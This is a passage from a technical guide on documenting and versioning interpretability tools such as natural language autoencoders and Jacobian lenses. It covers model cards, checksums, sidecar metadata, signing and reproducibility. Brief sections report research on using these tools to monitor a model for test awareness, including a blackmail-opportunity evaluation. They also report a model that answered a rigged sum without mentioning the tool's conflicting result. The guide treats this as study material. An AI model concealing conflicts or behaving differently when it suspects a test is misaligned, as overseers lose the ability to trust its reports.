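The choice of layer can decide whether an experiment works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a poem in which the model seemed to plan the rhyme "rabbit" in advance. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, changed related words, rebuilt an activation from the edited text and put it in place of the original. The rhyme did not change in Opus 4.6, but the same method consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA from the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The models differ too, so layer may not be the whole explanation. Still, a card should list the layers its author tried, including those where nothing happened.

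A method can also do worse on a different base model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat newly fitted Jacobian lenses at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Its author is a self-described beginner, and the main test was agreement with the model's next token, which a Jacobian lens is not designed to maximize. But the Jacobian lenses were also worse than the logit lens at predicting later tokens. Anyone who refits the fictional lens for another model should repeat the comparison with the logit lens before using it.

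Loading an artifact on the wrong checkpoint is a change of conditions too, though a program can often catch it.

### Output that may not reflect the computation

A tool can produce sensible output under the right conditions and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. An NLA's verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the most worrying possibility. They also say that their example summaries introduced unknown biases, because the prompt asked Claude to imagine what another model was "thinking about". When an explanation describes the model's expectations, some of the wording may come from a style the verbalizer learned from those examples.

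Training removes some of what the examples put in. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes adding a sentence to every example summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps. When Claude instead wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% of explanations within 200 steps. Neither addition helped to rebuild the activation. But false summaries in the same set of experiments had a lasting effect, so training can't be relied on to correct errors in the examples.

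A reconstructor can also score well when its output barely depends on the explanation. Solshine (2026), in *Gemma-4-E2B NLA AR (Activation Reconstructor)*, reports an average cosine similarity of 0.438 between original and rebuilt activations. Paraphrasing the explanation changed the similarity by 0.014, and deleting a whole claim changed it by 0.001. Solshine concludes that about 97% of the score does not depend on the explanation's content. This reconstructor had only 15 steps of training, so others may do better.

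The best evidence for NLAs comes from interventions. In a second experiment on the poem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the difference between the edited and original reconstructions to the model's activation. This steered Opus 4.6 away from "rabbit" about half the time. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model choose odd numbers more often than a random change did. These results support the explanations in those two cases, but the number experiment was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not replicate it on Anthropic's public service.

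Authors can also avoid overclaiming by describing the output accurately. A card in the *jspace-lenses* collection on Hugging Face says that a Jacobian lens reads what any layer is "thinking", while the README in CodeKK's copy of Anthropic's code says that it reads what an activation "is disposed to make the model say". The README's wording fits the formula better because J_l describes an average effect on the output over many prompts. In any one prompt, later layers may not use the word that the lens ranks first. The fictional card should use the README's wording and add that the hobbyist has not tested whether the listed words affect the answer.

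### Intended use when the output is evidence

A card for an ordinary model can describe the model's use as a task, such as detecting smiles. A card for an interpretability tool should specify which conclusions the evidence supports, because two people can use the tool for the same task and draw conclusions of very different strength.

| Use | Conclusion the user draws | Support the card should give | Fictional lens |
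|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring hypotheses | This idea is worth testing | The tool finds known answers more often than a simple baseline | Supported for English questions with one unstated step |
| Confirming a claim | The model used this concept | An error rate for claims of that kind, and an intervention or independent method | Not supported |
| Monitoring a deployed system | This answer needs action | False alarms and misses on realistic traffic, with a fixed threshold and a known cost | Not supported |

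A tool can be wrong fairly often and still be worth using for exploration. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its NLA explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before anything in the prompt indicated this. The explanations led researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. A wrong suggestion would mainly have wasted their time.

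But failing to find a problem using such a tool is weak evidence that there is none. In the test with automated agents described earlier, Anthropic reports that agents with NLAs but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without NLAs. That is a large improvement, but most attempts still failed.

An NLA explanation needs to be confirmed with a second method. In one case studied by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, and found that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's result. A card could describe the intended workflow as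 using the NLA to suggest an explanation and another method to test it.

Monitoring is the most demanding use because the tool has to work on cases that nobody selected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation for any of them mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, they flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. A rate of 4% would mean 400 false alarms in 10,000 transcripts, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.

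Their measure also missed cases. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but explanations from neighbouring tokens did not mention this suspicion. The researchers recommend using the score to compare conditions and warn against reading it as a probability. The compute required is another obstacle, since the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads.

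A lens takes much less compute to run. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* reports that monitoring with one adds almost no compute while a model is writing, provided the dictionary of words is small. The analysis is about compute and does not assess what the output means. A monitor that needs little compute but has an unknown rate of false alarms could still waste a lot of its users' time.

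An out-of-scope statement should name the use that readers will find tempting. Solshine's role-play card does this well. It recommends the SAE as an example of how to train one, as a baseline for tests at the same precision and for research on role-keeping. It advises against detecting deception or lies and against safety monitoring. The fictional card could say:

"This lens is intended for finding words worth investigating in English questions. The presence or absence of a word in its list does not prove whether the model used that concept. The lens is not intended for monitoring a deployed model, because nobody has measured its false alarms."

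### Licence and maintenance are separate questions

The README in CodeKK's copy of Anthropic's *jacobian-lens* repository explains how to fit and read a lens but has no section on intended use. It opens with the notice "Reference implementation. Not maintained and not accepting contributions," so users shouldn't expect fixes. It gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets users copy, change and sell the code. A company could therefore legally build a monitoring product on it, but neither the notice nor the licence gives any reason to think the product would work.

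Maintenance status can mislead users about quality, since unmaintained code may still calculate a lens correctly and an active project may publish an SAE with meaningless labels. The notice is still useful because users learn from it that they may have to adapt the code themselves when other software changes. Anthropic's *headvis*, a tool for viewing a language model's attention heads, has a similar notice. In it, Anthropic also gives an address for reporting security problems and states that it does not commit to fixing them.

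A small release can cover the three subjects in a line each. For the fictional lens, the hobbyist would name the licence, say that they plan no updates but will correct errors on the card, and state the intended use. Combining the three lines into "for research use only" leaves readers unsure whether the author is imposing a legal condition or reporting a lack of evidence.

### Where to put a warning

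Solshine's role-play card puts three notices above the loading code, so users have to scroll past them to reach it. The notices cover the role-play labels, the keyword program and the 4-bit model.

Other cards put the code first. Solshine's reconstructor card gives the loading code, then the average similarity of 0.438, and later, under "Limitations", the finding that 97% of this score is unrelated to the explanation. Someone could copy both the code and the score without reaching that finding. Solshine's *NLA / Activation-Verbalizer research checkpoints* begins with a prominent notice that the work is unfinished. Near the end, Solshine gives the more useful warning that the verbalizers can identify which broad subject an activation came from but not its finer content.

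ceselder, in *nanonla-l24-av-qwen3-8b*, splits the warnings by type. The card explains before the code that users must insert the activation by a particular formula, which differs from the NLA paper's usual method. The last section says that whether the explanations are faithful is an open question and refers readers to the paper. The formula belongs near the code, but the question of faithfulness matters just as much to someone who has followed every step correctly and is reading the output.

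A detailed warning is less effective if readers must follow a link to find it. In a blog post for Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin warn near the top that NLAs can produce incorrect explanations, then refer readers to the paper's limitations section for details. They could have added, in one sentence, that only about a quarter of specific details were true in one test.

Hugging Face also adds its own loading instructions to the page, which authors don't control. For ceselder's verbalizer, these instructions load the model as an ordinary chat model and prompt it with "Who are you?". A user who copies them will skip the special formula, wherever the author put the warning.

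The model card experiments described earlier did not measure whether readers follow warnings, so they don't show where a warning should go. A direct test could put the role-play SAE's warning above the code for one group and below it for another, then count how many people in each group describe the SAE as a lie detector.

The role-play card's warnings are long, so users may well not read them. Two of its three notices ask people to read them before use and the third is labeled "Important", so it is hard to tell which matters most. The author could use one or two sentences above the code to warn about errors that would change a user's conclusion without producing an error message, and put the details further down. For that SAE, one sentence would be enough: "The 'deceptive' label means that the model dropped an assigned role, not that it lied."

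Authors can also put a limitation next to the number it affects. If the 0.438 and the 97% were in the same sentence, anyone who copied the score would have to leave out the warning deliberately. Neither method guarantees that people will read the warning, but both require less effort from readers than a separate section does.

### Dated corrections

A card can become wrong after its author runs another test. Solshine's reconstructor card has an update at the top, dated 19 May 2026, that extends a comparison with one of Anthropic's NLAs from 10 examples to 50. One judge preferred Anthropic's explanations in 49 of 50 cases and another in 48 of 49. The two NLAs read different base models, so the gap may not be due to training alone.

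The card is less clear about an earlier retraction. It mentions one but leaves the explanation to a separate history file, so someone who had relied on an older version can't tell from the card which claim to discard. A correction should give the date, the old statement, the new one, the reason and the results it affects. On the fictional card, it might look like this:

"2 October 2026: We no longer describe the lens as showing what the model is thinking, because the tests don't support that claim. We now describe it as listing words that an activation tends to make the model output. The lens file and test results have not changed."

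Keeping the old statement visible helps people who have already quoted it. They can see from the last sentence that they don't need to download the file again or repeat their experiments.

The author also has to correct every card the problem affects. Solshine's trivia SAE card reports the same probe results as the role-play card, apparently from the same labelled answers, but it has only the warning about keywords and not the one about role-play. Copies on other sites are harder to fix because the author may not know they exist. A date on each correction at least lets readers see whether a copy or the original is newer.

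## Commit hashes, checksums and sidecar files

In the correction on the fictional card, the hobbyist tells users that the lens file has not changed. Users currently have to trust the hobbyist on this, but a published checksum would let anyone confirm it in a few seconds. Other identifiers can link the file to the base model, code and data used to make it.

### How Git computes a commit hash

Most developers use Git to record the history of their code, and Hugging Face also keeps models in Git repositories. Git's documentation has worked examples of each step in calculating a hash.

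Git first hashes each file's contents, leaving out the file's name at this stage. It adds a short header with the word "blob" and the length of the contents, then runs the result through SHA-1, a function that turns any input into 160 bits, written as 40 hexadecimal digits. For a file that contains only "what is up, doc?", the header is "blob 16" followed by a zero byte, and the hash is bd9dbf5aae1a3862dd1526723246b20206e5fc37.

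For each folder, Git then writes a list called a tree, with the name, type and hash of everything inside, and hashes the list in the same way. Changing a file changes its hash, which changes the hash of every folder above it.

A commit is a few lines of text containing the hash of the top-level tree, the hash of the previous (parent) commit, the names of the author and committer with the time, and the message. The commit hash is the SHA-1 of this text and its header. In the documentation's example, three successive commits have hashes beginning fdf4fc3, cac0cab and 1a410ef. Because each commit after the first contains its parent's hash, correcting a typo in the first commit's message would change all three hashes.

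Two people who commit identical files get the same tree hash but normally get different commit hashes, because a commit also records who made it and when. Anyone who finds two different commit hashes should compare the tree hashes before concluding that the code differs.

### Uncommitted changes

Git builds the tree from the staging area, which holds the changes a user has marked for the next commit. Edits that exist only in the working folder don't affect the hash. Suppose the script in the hobbyist's last commit fits a lens on 50 prompts. The hobbyist changes 50 to 100, runs the script without committing the change, and publishes the resulting lens with the last commit's hash. Anyone can download the code that the hash identifies, but that code fits a lens on 50 prompts instead of 100.

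A clean-tree flag records whether there were uncommitted edits when the program ran. A script can set it by running `git status --porcelain`, which prints nothing if there is nothing to commit. The command skips files that Git is set to ignore and packages installed elsewhere on the computer, so the flag misses changes to them. If the tree isn't clean, the simplest remedy is to commit the edits and run the script again. If a second run isn't practical, the author can publish the output of `git diff HEAD`, which shows uncommitted edits to files that Git already tracks.

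### Pinning a download to a revision

A revision on Hugging Face is a commit in the model's repository. Code that loads a model by name alone gets the newest commit on the main branch. If the code also passes a commit hash as the `revision` argument, it gets the files as they were at that commit, whatever the owner has uploaded since.

The commit hash also covers the model weights, although they are usually too large for Git to store directly. The repository instead stores a small pointer file for each large file, containing its size and SHA-256 checksum. Changing the weights changes the checksum in the pointer file, and therefore the commit hash.

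solarkyle's Hugging Face card lists revisions, but its loading code doesn't request them. Someone who copies the code gets the current Gemma weights, with no warning if Google has changed them. Adding the revision as an argument to the call would prevent this.

A commit hash identifies a version of the files but doesn't preserve it. If the owner deletes the repository or rewrites its history, readers can still tell from the hash on the card which version is missing.

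### What a shortened hash costs

solarkyle shortened each revision to 12 characters, such as fee6332c1aba for Gemma 4 E4B. Twelve characters hold 48 bits, which allows about 281 trillion values. A collection of n commits has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any two share a value is approximately

p ≈ n(n − 1) / (2 × 2⁴⁸)

The first 12 characters of a commit hash are enough to make an accidental match very unlikely. Among 10,000 commits there are about 50 million pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shares its first 12 characters is about 2 in 10 million. With seven characters, the length of the short hashes above, the chance is about 17%.

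Shortened commit hashes offer little protection against someone who wants to create a match. A repository's owner could prepare a harmless commit and a harmful one, then vary the spacing in each message until the first 12 characters of the two hashes agree. This takes roughly 20 million attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in seconds. Matching a short hash that someone else has already published takes about 281 trillion attempts, or about eight hours on a good graphics card making 10 billion attempts a second.

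Full SHA-1 hashes are far harder to match, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same one. A hobbyist's lens is an unlikely target for such an attack, so convenience is the better reason to give all 40 characters. Hugging Face's download library requires the full hash, and a user who has only 12 characters must first look up the rest in the repository's history.

### The SHA-256 check

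SHA-256 gives any file a 256-bit checksum, written as 64 characters. In standard text encoding, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, but their checksums begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. Nobody has published two different inputs with the same SHA-256 checksum.

To check a download, a user runs one command and compares the output with the published value:

```
sha256sum open-4b-jlens.safetensors
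```

On a Mac the command is `shasum -a 256`. If all 64 characters match, the user has the same bytes that the author hashed. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the download may have stopped early, the author may have uploaded a new version, or someone may have tampered with the file. Even saving the same matrices again with one extra line of metadata changes the checksum.

A matching checksum is not evidence of who made the file or whether it works. The faulty Olmo lenses described earlier would have had valid checksums.

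If a checksum is stored next to its file, anyone who takes over the account can replace both. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a standards group that works on records of where media came from, raises this problem with SPDX, a format for listing software components. SPDX files are unsigned, so an attacker can change the checksums in them. The hobbyist can make tampering harder by also posting the checksum somewhere with a separate login, such as GitHub.

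### Three places for metadata

The settings and identifiers need to be stored where a program can read them. Small releases put them in a sidecar file, the header of the weights file, or a Python object saved with the weights.

Several NLAs come with an nla_meta.yaml sidecar. AlexWortega's lists the character that marks where the activation goes in the prompt, that character's token ID (149705), the IDs of the tokens on either side (29 and 522), the prompt templates and two scales. ceselder's *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA* calls the file "the sidecar contract" and also records the layer number in it.

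The neighbouring IDs help detect tokenizer changes. The loader tokenizes the prompt with the user's installed tokenizer, finds the marker, and checks all three IDs. If the tokenizer has changed and now merges the marker with an adjacent character, the program stops with an error. Without this check, it could put the activation in the wrong place and still produce fluent text.

*NLA warmstart data (Qwen3-8B, layer 24)*, a set of training data for NLAs, includes a sidecar for every data file and describes the sidecars as required. According to its page, loaders check the token IDs, templates and scales against the live tokenizer at startup. That can't be quite right for the scales, because a tokenizer has no information about what norm an activation should have. A program can read a scale from the sidecar and apply it, but it needs other evidence to detect a wrong scale.

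A sidecar also helps only if the code reads it. AlexWortega's example reads the marker and templates from nla_meta.yaml, but computes the scale as the square root of 2,048 and hardcodes the layer as 19. The sidecar lists the layer as 18, which is the same place, because the software counts the model's input as number 0. Anyone who reused the code with a later version of the tool could apply the old scale.

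Some authors publish the settings only as human-readable text. anicka's *nla-qwen3-4b-universal-av* lists them in a table headed "Injection protocol (the part everyone gets wrong)". The table specifies that each activation should be rescaled to a length of 150, never multiplied by 150. Multiplying would give an activation of length 60 a length of 9,000 instead of 150. A sidecar field written as `scale: 150` could mean either operation, so field names need as much care as the numbers.

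In the same table, users give a layer's depth as the nearest of 13 allowed percentages. Layer 13 of 36 is 36.1% of the way through the model, so the correct value is 40, not 32. A program does this rounding more reliably than a person working by hand.

#### Metadata inside the weights file

Safetensors is a file format for model weights. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* describes it as a safe alternative to pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header that follows. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. It can also include a `__metadata__` section for anything the author wants to add.

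Programs can read a safetensors header without loading the weights or running any code from the file. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* demonstrates this with GPT-2, requesting the first eight bytes and then the header. The entry for one tensor describes 768 four-byte numbers, which matches the 3,072 bytes between its start and end positions. GPT-2's metadata section contains only the name of the software format, so using safetensors doesn't guarantee that a file records its provenance. The example also reads from the main branch, so it could return a different header if the owner replaced the file.

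#### Metadata inside a pickled file

A pickled file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the user's computer. Opening a malicious one can delete files or steal passwords.

camilablank's *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has pairs of lenses for eight models. Every lens.pt file includes its own provenance, with the model, the dataset, the settings and the Git commit. This is more than most small releases record, and some of it affects how a user should read the lens. These lenses map to the second-to-last layer, for example, and each comes from only 25 prompts.

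The card's loading code passes `weights_only=False` to PyTorch, which lets the file run code. A user who follows these instructions has to trust the file before reading the information that might justify that trust. There is no sign that camilablank's files are harmful, but a user can't confirm they are safe by opening them this way.

Users with a current version of PyTorch could try `weights_only=True` first. This limits the file to tensors and a few simple types, and the listed contents appear to qualify. The author could also copy the provenance into a JSON sidecar or use safetensors, as camilablank does for another lens in the same repository. AlexWortega's example uses the same setting for a file that should contain a single matrix, where it is probably unnecessary.

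| | Sidecar | Safetensors header | Pickled file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable without running code from the file | Yes | Yes | Not with the call on camilablank's card |
| Can hold the weights file's own checksum | Yes | No | No |
| Still there if someone copies only the weights | No | Yes | Yes |

Writing a checksum into a file changes the file, and therefore its checksum, so the sidecar is the best place for the full record. Repeating the base model's name and revision in the header gives some protection if the two files become separated.

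### Binding a lens to an exact checkpoint

Software can use this metadata to block mismatched models and lenses. The Jacobian Lens Playground, ktangri's app for chatting with a model while watching a lens, offers only the exact checkpoints that have a fitted lens and a tested chat format. The published Gemma 4 lenses were fitted to pretrained models, which are poor at conversation. The app could run these lenses on the chat versions, whose activations have the same length, but it hides them from chat mode because, according to ktangri, swapping in a chat model "would invalidate the fitted lens".

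solarkyle handles a similar case by fitting separate lenses for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and for a modified copy from another publisher. Each has its own revision in the table.

The Playground's rule may exclude some combinations that would work, such as a lens on a lightly fine-tuned copy of its base model. The rule is still a sensible default, because loading a mismatched lens produces no error message. An expert could override it after testing the combination.

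The Playground identifies its current model only by name, as Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B, so it shares the weakness of the cards that omit the revision. The app's fitting script writes metadata for the catalogue automatically, which avoids typing errors, but its example command also identifies the model only by name. A script like this could look up and save the commit hash when it downloads the model.

C2PA recommends recording the base model and the training data as ingredients of any adapter, a small set of weights that modifies a larger model. This advice applies to AlexWortega's and ceselder's NLAs, which consist mainly of adapters. C2PA also suggests treating each published training checkpoint as a separate item with a reference to the one before it. ceselder's sidecar is a copy of the one from an earlier training stage. The copied settings may still be correct, but the card lists nothing in the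 sidecar that would distinguish the final weights from the earlier ones.

### Checked fields and free text

AlexWortega's card has both kinds of information, and the errors are in the text that no program reads. Its provenance section has the wrong address for the code and the wrong lead author for the NLA paper.

AlexWortega cites the paper as "Lin et al. 2026" and gives the lead author as Kit Lin. The paper has 20 authors, none of them named Lin, and the first is Kit Fraser-Taliente. The citation on kitft's Hugging Face release card matches the paper.

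kitft's *NLA Models* links to a GitHub repository called natural_language_autoencoders, which AlexWortega's section correctly names as the reference implementation. The mistake is in the line for AlexWortega's own modified code, so the right address for the original doesn't help a reader find the code that trained this tool.

A wrong token ID in the sidecar would have caused an error the first time someone ran the tool, but the wrong address and author cause no error, so they can stay on the card indefinitely. Whoever writes the card can reduce this risk by citing the code's repository and commit hash, then testing both with a fresh download before publishing.

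### A sidecar for the fictional lens

The hobbyist never recorded where the 100 prompts came from, so the first job is to trace them. Their computer still has the prompts in a text file, the fitting script and several downloaded datasets. The hobbyist runs the script's selection step on one of the datasets, using the seed from the script's settings, and gets the same 100 prompts. The revisions are easier to trace because Hugging Face's library names folders in its download cache after the commits the files came from.

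The hobbyist sets the clean-tree flag to true because the code's repository has no uncommitted edits and its last commit is older than the lens. This is weaker evidence than a flag the script sets during the fit, since an edit made and later undone would leave no trace. The hobbyist discloses this in the third line of the sidecar.

Every name, number and hash in this file is fictional:

```json
{
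  "fictional_example": true,
  "recorded_during_fit": false,
  "artifact": {
    "file": "open-4b-jlens.safetensors",
    "sha256": "9f3c7a1e5b08d2c4e6714fa903bd8e52c71a960f4d2be8357ae0c19b62f5d804"
  },
  "base_model": {
    "repo": "example-org/open-4b",
    "revision": "4b7e21d9a0c5f38e916d2b74ef083ac5d7619e20",
    "compression": "none"
  },
  "tokenizer": {
    "repo": "example-org/open-4b",
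    "revision": "4b7e21d9a0c5f38e916d2b74ef083ac5d7619e20"
  },
  "code": {
    "repo": "example-user/lens-fit",
    "commit": "c83f05ae7d1b642e09f7a5d3b6c8402f1e95ad7b",
    "clean_tree": true
  },
  "data": {
    "dataset": "example-org/english-text",
    "revision": "07da93b1e4f26c583ab0d1975ce8f642b91d073e",
    "split": "train",
    "selection_seed": 17,
    "n_prompts": 100,
    "prompts_sha256": "5d82e0f419c7ba36f0a4d58e7231cb9f86e50da2b94f176c3e08fd75a1c2946b"
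  },
  "settings": {
    "source_layers": "0 to 34",
    "target_layer": 35,
    "captured_at": "output of each layer, counting the first as 0",
    "max_prompt_tokens": 128,
    "skipped_tokens_at_start": 4,
    "precision": "bfloat16"
  },
  "libraries": {
    "python": "3.12.8",
    "torch": "2.10.0",
    "transformers": "5.3.0",
    "safetensors": "0.7.0"
  },
  "evaluation": {
    "file": "eval-500.csv",
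    "sha256": "e15b90d738ac4f62b7d01e9a5f8362cb04e9d71ca6358bf0d24c7e198b60f3a5"
  }
}
```

The hobbyist names the sidecar open-4b-jlens.safetensors.meta.json so that people can see which lens it describes when both are in a folder of downloads. SLSA's *Distributing provenance*, part of an older version of a software security standard, recommends this kind of name. It also recommends tying each record to one file instead of a whole release, because authors often add files later. If the hobbyist uploads a second lens, that lens should have its own sidecar.

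SLSA also advises making a new release rather than overwriting a published record. That is strict for a misspelt dataset name, which the hobbyist could fix with a dated note while Git keeps the old version. But if the lens itself changes, a new file name and sidecar will prevent confusion.

### Verifying the sidecar

A user starts with the lens. They run `sha256sum` on the file and compare the result with the sidecar, and preferably with the copy of the checksum on GitHub. Then they load the base model and tokenizer at the recorded revision:

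```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    meta["base_model"]["repo"],
    revision=meta["base_model"]["revision"])
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(
    meta["tokenizer"]["repo"],
    revision=meta["tokenizer"]["revision"])
```

The tokenizer has its own entry because a mismatch is easy to miss. The lens scores each token ID in the vocabulary, and the tokenizer converts those IDs into words. If the numbering has changed, correct scores will appear beside the wrong words.

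To check the data, the user downloads the dataset at the recorded revision, runs the selection step with seed 17 and compares the hash of the resulting text file with the prompt checksum. The checksum is needed because a seed picks the same items only if the code and dataset order are also the same. To check the code, the user checks out the commit and compares the script's settings with those in the sidecar.

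Finally, they hash eval-500.csv and count the rows in which each lens found the target. The totals should be 310 and 270, as on the card.

| Item | What a successful check shows | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Lens checksum | The user has the bytes that the hobbyist hashed | Who made the lens, and whether it works |
| Model and tokenizer revisions | The user has loaded the versions in the sidecar | That the hobbyist fitted the lens on them |
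| Code commit | The user has the named version of the code | That this code produced the lens |
| Clean-tree flag | Nothing, since the user can't check it afterwards | That no uncommitted edits affected the fit |
| Prompt checksum | The dataset, revision and seed lead to the same prompts | That the fit used those prompts |
| Settings | The sidecar agrees with the script | That the hobbyist didn't override them |
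| Library versions | The user has installed the same versions | That the hobbyist used them for the fit |
| Evaluation checksum | The results file is the one the hobbyist described | That the results came from this lens |

Most entries in the right-hand column rely on the hobbyist's account of what happened. Rerunning the fit would test much of that account, if repeated runs give the same result. A careless author could also fill in every field and get some wrong, though wrong hashes are easier to catch than wrong sentences because they lead to the wrong file or to none.

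### What a signature adds

A digital signature connects a file to an identity. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Someone who replaces the file can calculate a new checksum but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign a model that has many files. The software lists the files with a hash for each, signs the list, and saves the result as a separate file. One signature can cover the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and the author doesn't have to repackage them. For the fictional release, it could also cover the sidecar and the evaluation results.

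The owner of a signing key has to keep it safe and replace it if it leaks. Google (2025), announcing version 1.0 of the signing software, recommends avoiding this work by using Sigstore, a set of free tools that link signatures to identities instead of long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then stores the signature and certificate in a public log, where anyone can look for signatures they didn't expect.

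According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, verification has no default setting, unlike signing. The person verifying has to supply the identity they expect, because without it a valid signature would show only that somebody had signed the file.

IBM's *Signature verification* gives a command that checks that the signature on a model came from a particular IBM email address. Users must first make sure that they have downloaded the large files, not just the pointers to them, and that they haven't added or changed anything. The instructions also show how unchecked text can go wrong. The text specifies version 1.0.1 of the signing library, but the command beneath it installs 1.1.1.

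A signature can exclude some files. One of Sigstore's examples excludes README.md, which is the model card on Hugging Face. This would let a hobbyist correct the card without signing again, but it would also let someone who stole their account delete a warning without invalidating the signature.

Signed statements can still be false. If the fictional hobbyist signed a sidecar that named the wrong dataset, the signature would still verify. In Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), users decide whether they trust an identity before they check its signature. If a claim turns out to be wrong, they can trust that author less in future.

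### SLSA and its levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for how well a record of a file's origin resists mistakes and tampering. The current version, 1.2, has one track for how software is built and another for its source code. SLSA recommends a format for provenance but doesn't require one.

SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels. Level 0 has no requirements. At Level 1, the build system automatically records who built the package, by what process and from what main input. This helps people trace and prevent mistakes, but SLSA describes the record as "trivial to bypass or forge". Level 2 requires a hosted build service that generates and signs the provenance itself, so the author can't simply type in a false record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate jobs from one another and keep the signing keys out of reach of the author's code.

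The fictional sidecar does not reach Level 1, because the hobbyist wrote it by hand after the fit. Having the fitting script write it would provide most of the benefits of Level 1. Level 2 is a much larger step, because the hobbyist would have to move the lens fitting from home to a hosted service that can run a 4-billion-parameter model and sign a record of the job.

### Whether a one-person release needs them

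Google recommends Sigstore as the default way to sign models, and Sigstore's developers want every training pipeline to use it. Their examples include a rogue employee who releases a model in the company's name. That threat doesn't apply to a hobbyist without employees, and opening a lens in safetensors format doesn't run code from the file. A signature doesn't prevent the more likely problems, which are a wrong base model, an unrecorded setting or a mistake on the card.

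Users also learn little from proof that a certain email address signed the lens if they have never heard of the hobbyist who published it. If that address appears only on the card, anyone who takes over the account can replace it along with everything else. Signing also reduces the privacy of a hobbyist who publishes under a pseudonym, because Sigstore's log is permanent and the certificate includes the identity used to sign.

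Signing takes one command and becomes more useful over time. Someone who trusted a developer's first lens can confirm that the same person signed the second. A signature also helps when other people copy the lens to their own sites, where the original account's login doesn't protect users.

For the fictional lens, the first additions should be full-length revision hashes, the sidecar and a second copy of the checksum. These take perhaps an hour if the records still exist, and they address the mistakes users are most likely to encounter. A signature becomes worthwhile once others redistribute the lens or load it automatically. SLSA Level 2 makes sense only if the fit already runs on a service that can produce the signed record.

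## Whether a documented release can be reproduced

The record for the fictional lens is now detailed enough for a stranger to rerun the fit. Whether the rerun succeeds depends on whether they wanted the same file, the same numbers to within a small error, or the same conclusion about the base model.

### Same bytes, same numbers or same conclusion

| Outcome | How to test for it | What the record needs |
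|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | Compare the checksums of the two lens files | Every field of the sidecar, plus the type and number of GPUs, the batch size and any date stored in the file |
| Same numbers within a tolerance | Compare matrices or test scores, with a limit chosen beforehand | Base model revision, code or exact formula, prompts, settings, and the measure used for the comparison |
| Same conclusion | Repeat the test, with new prompts or new code if possible | The claim, base model, metric, baseline and test questions |

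Steps that only select and copy text can produce identical bytes when rerun. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) uses a lens for an Italian language model, fitted on 100 passages from Wikipedia. The release includes the date of the Wikipedia copy, the sampling method and the seed instead of the passages. A sample rebuilt from these details on a different machine two weeks later matched the original byte for byte.

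A rerun is less likely to reproduce a fitted lens exactly, sometimes for a trivial reason. The files in Kameshr's *jspace-lenses* on Hugging Face store their creation time, which would change a rerun's checksum even if the matrices were identical. Comparing the matrices instead of the files avoids this problem.

Knowing how much correct results vary helps in choosing a tolerance. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports that recomputing part of a published lens for another model gave a cosine similarity of 0.9984 with the original. Two fits of one Olmo checkpoint on separate sets of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.9870. The faulty attempt mentioned earlier, which matched at 0.96, would have passed a minimum similarity of 0.95. A minimum of 0.99 would have rejected it, but might also reject a correct fit on different prompts.

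How these matrices are compared also matters, because the residual stream carries much of each activation forward unchanged, which makes any two of them partly alike. The same developer found that a model with random weights scored 0.509 against the fully trained one, and 0.008 after subtracting the part that passes straight through.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. The fictional lens's sidecar lists the precision as bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can store only even whole numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds to 256:

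(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

More digits reduce the discrepancy but don't remove it. In Python, which normally uses 64 bits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and combines their partial results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) states that software chooses different multiplication routines for different GPUs, and that these routines add in different orders. The batch size, meaning how many inputs the GPU processes together, can also change the order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a routine may give the same answer every time at one batch size but a different answer at another. The fictional sidecar records neither the GPU nor the batch size, so the hobbyist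 should add both.

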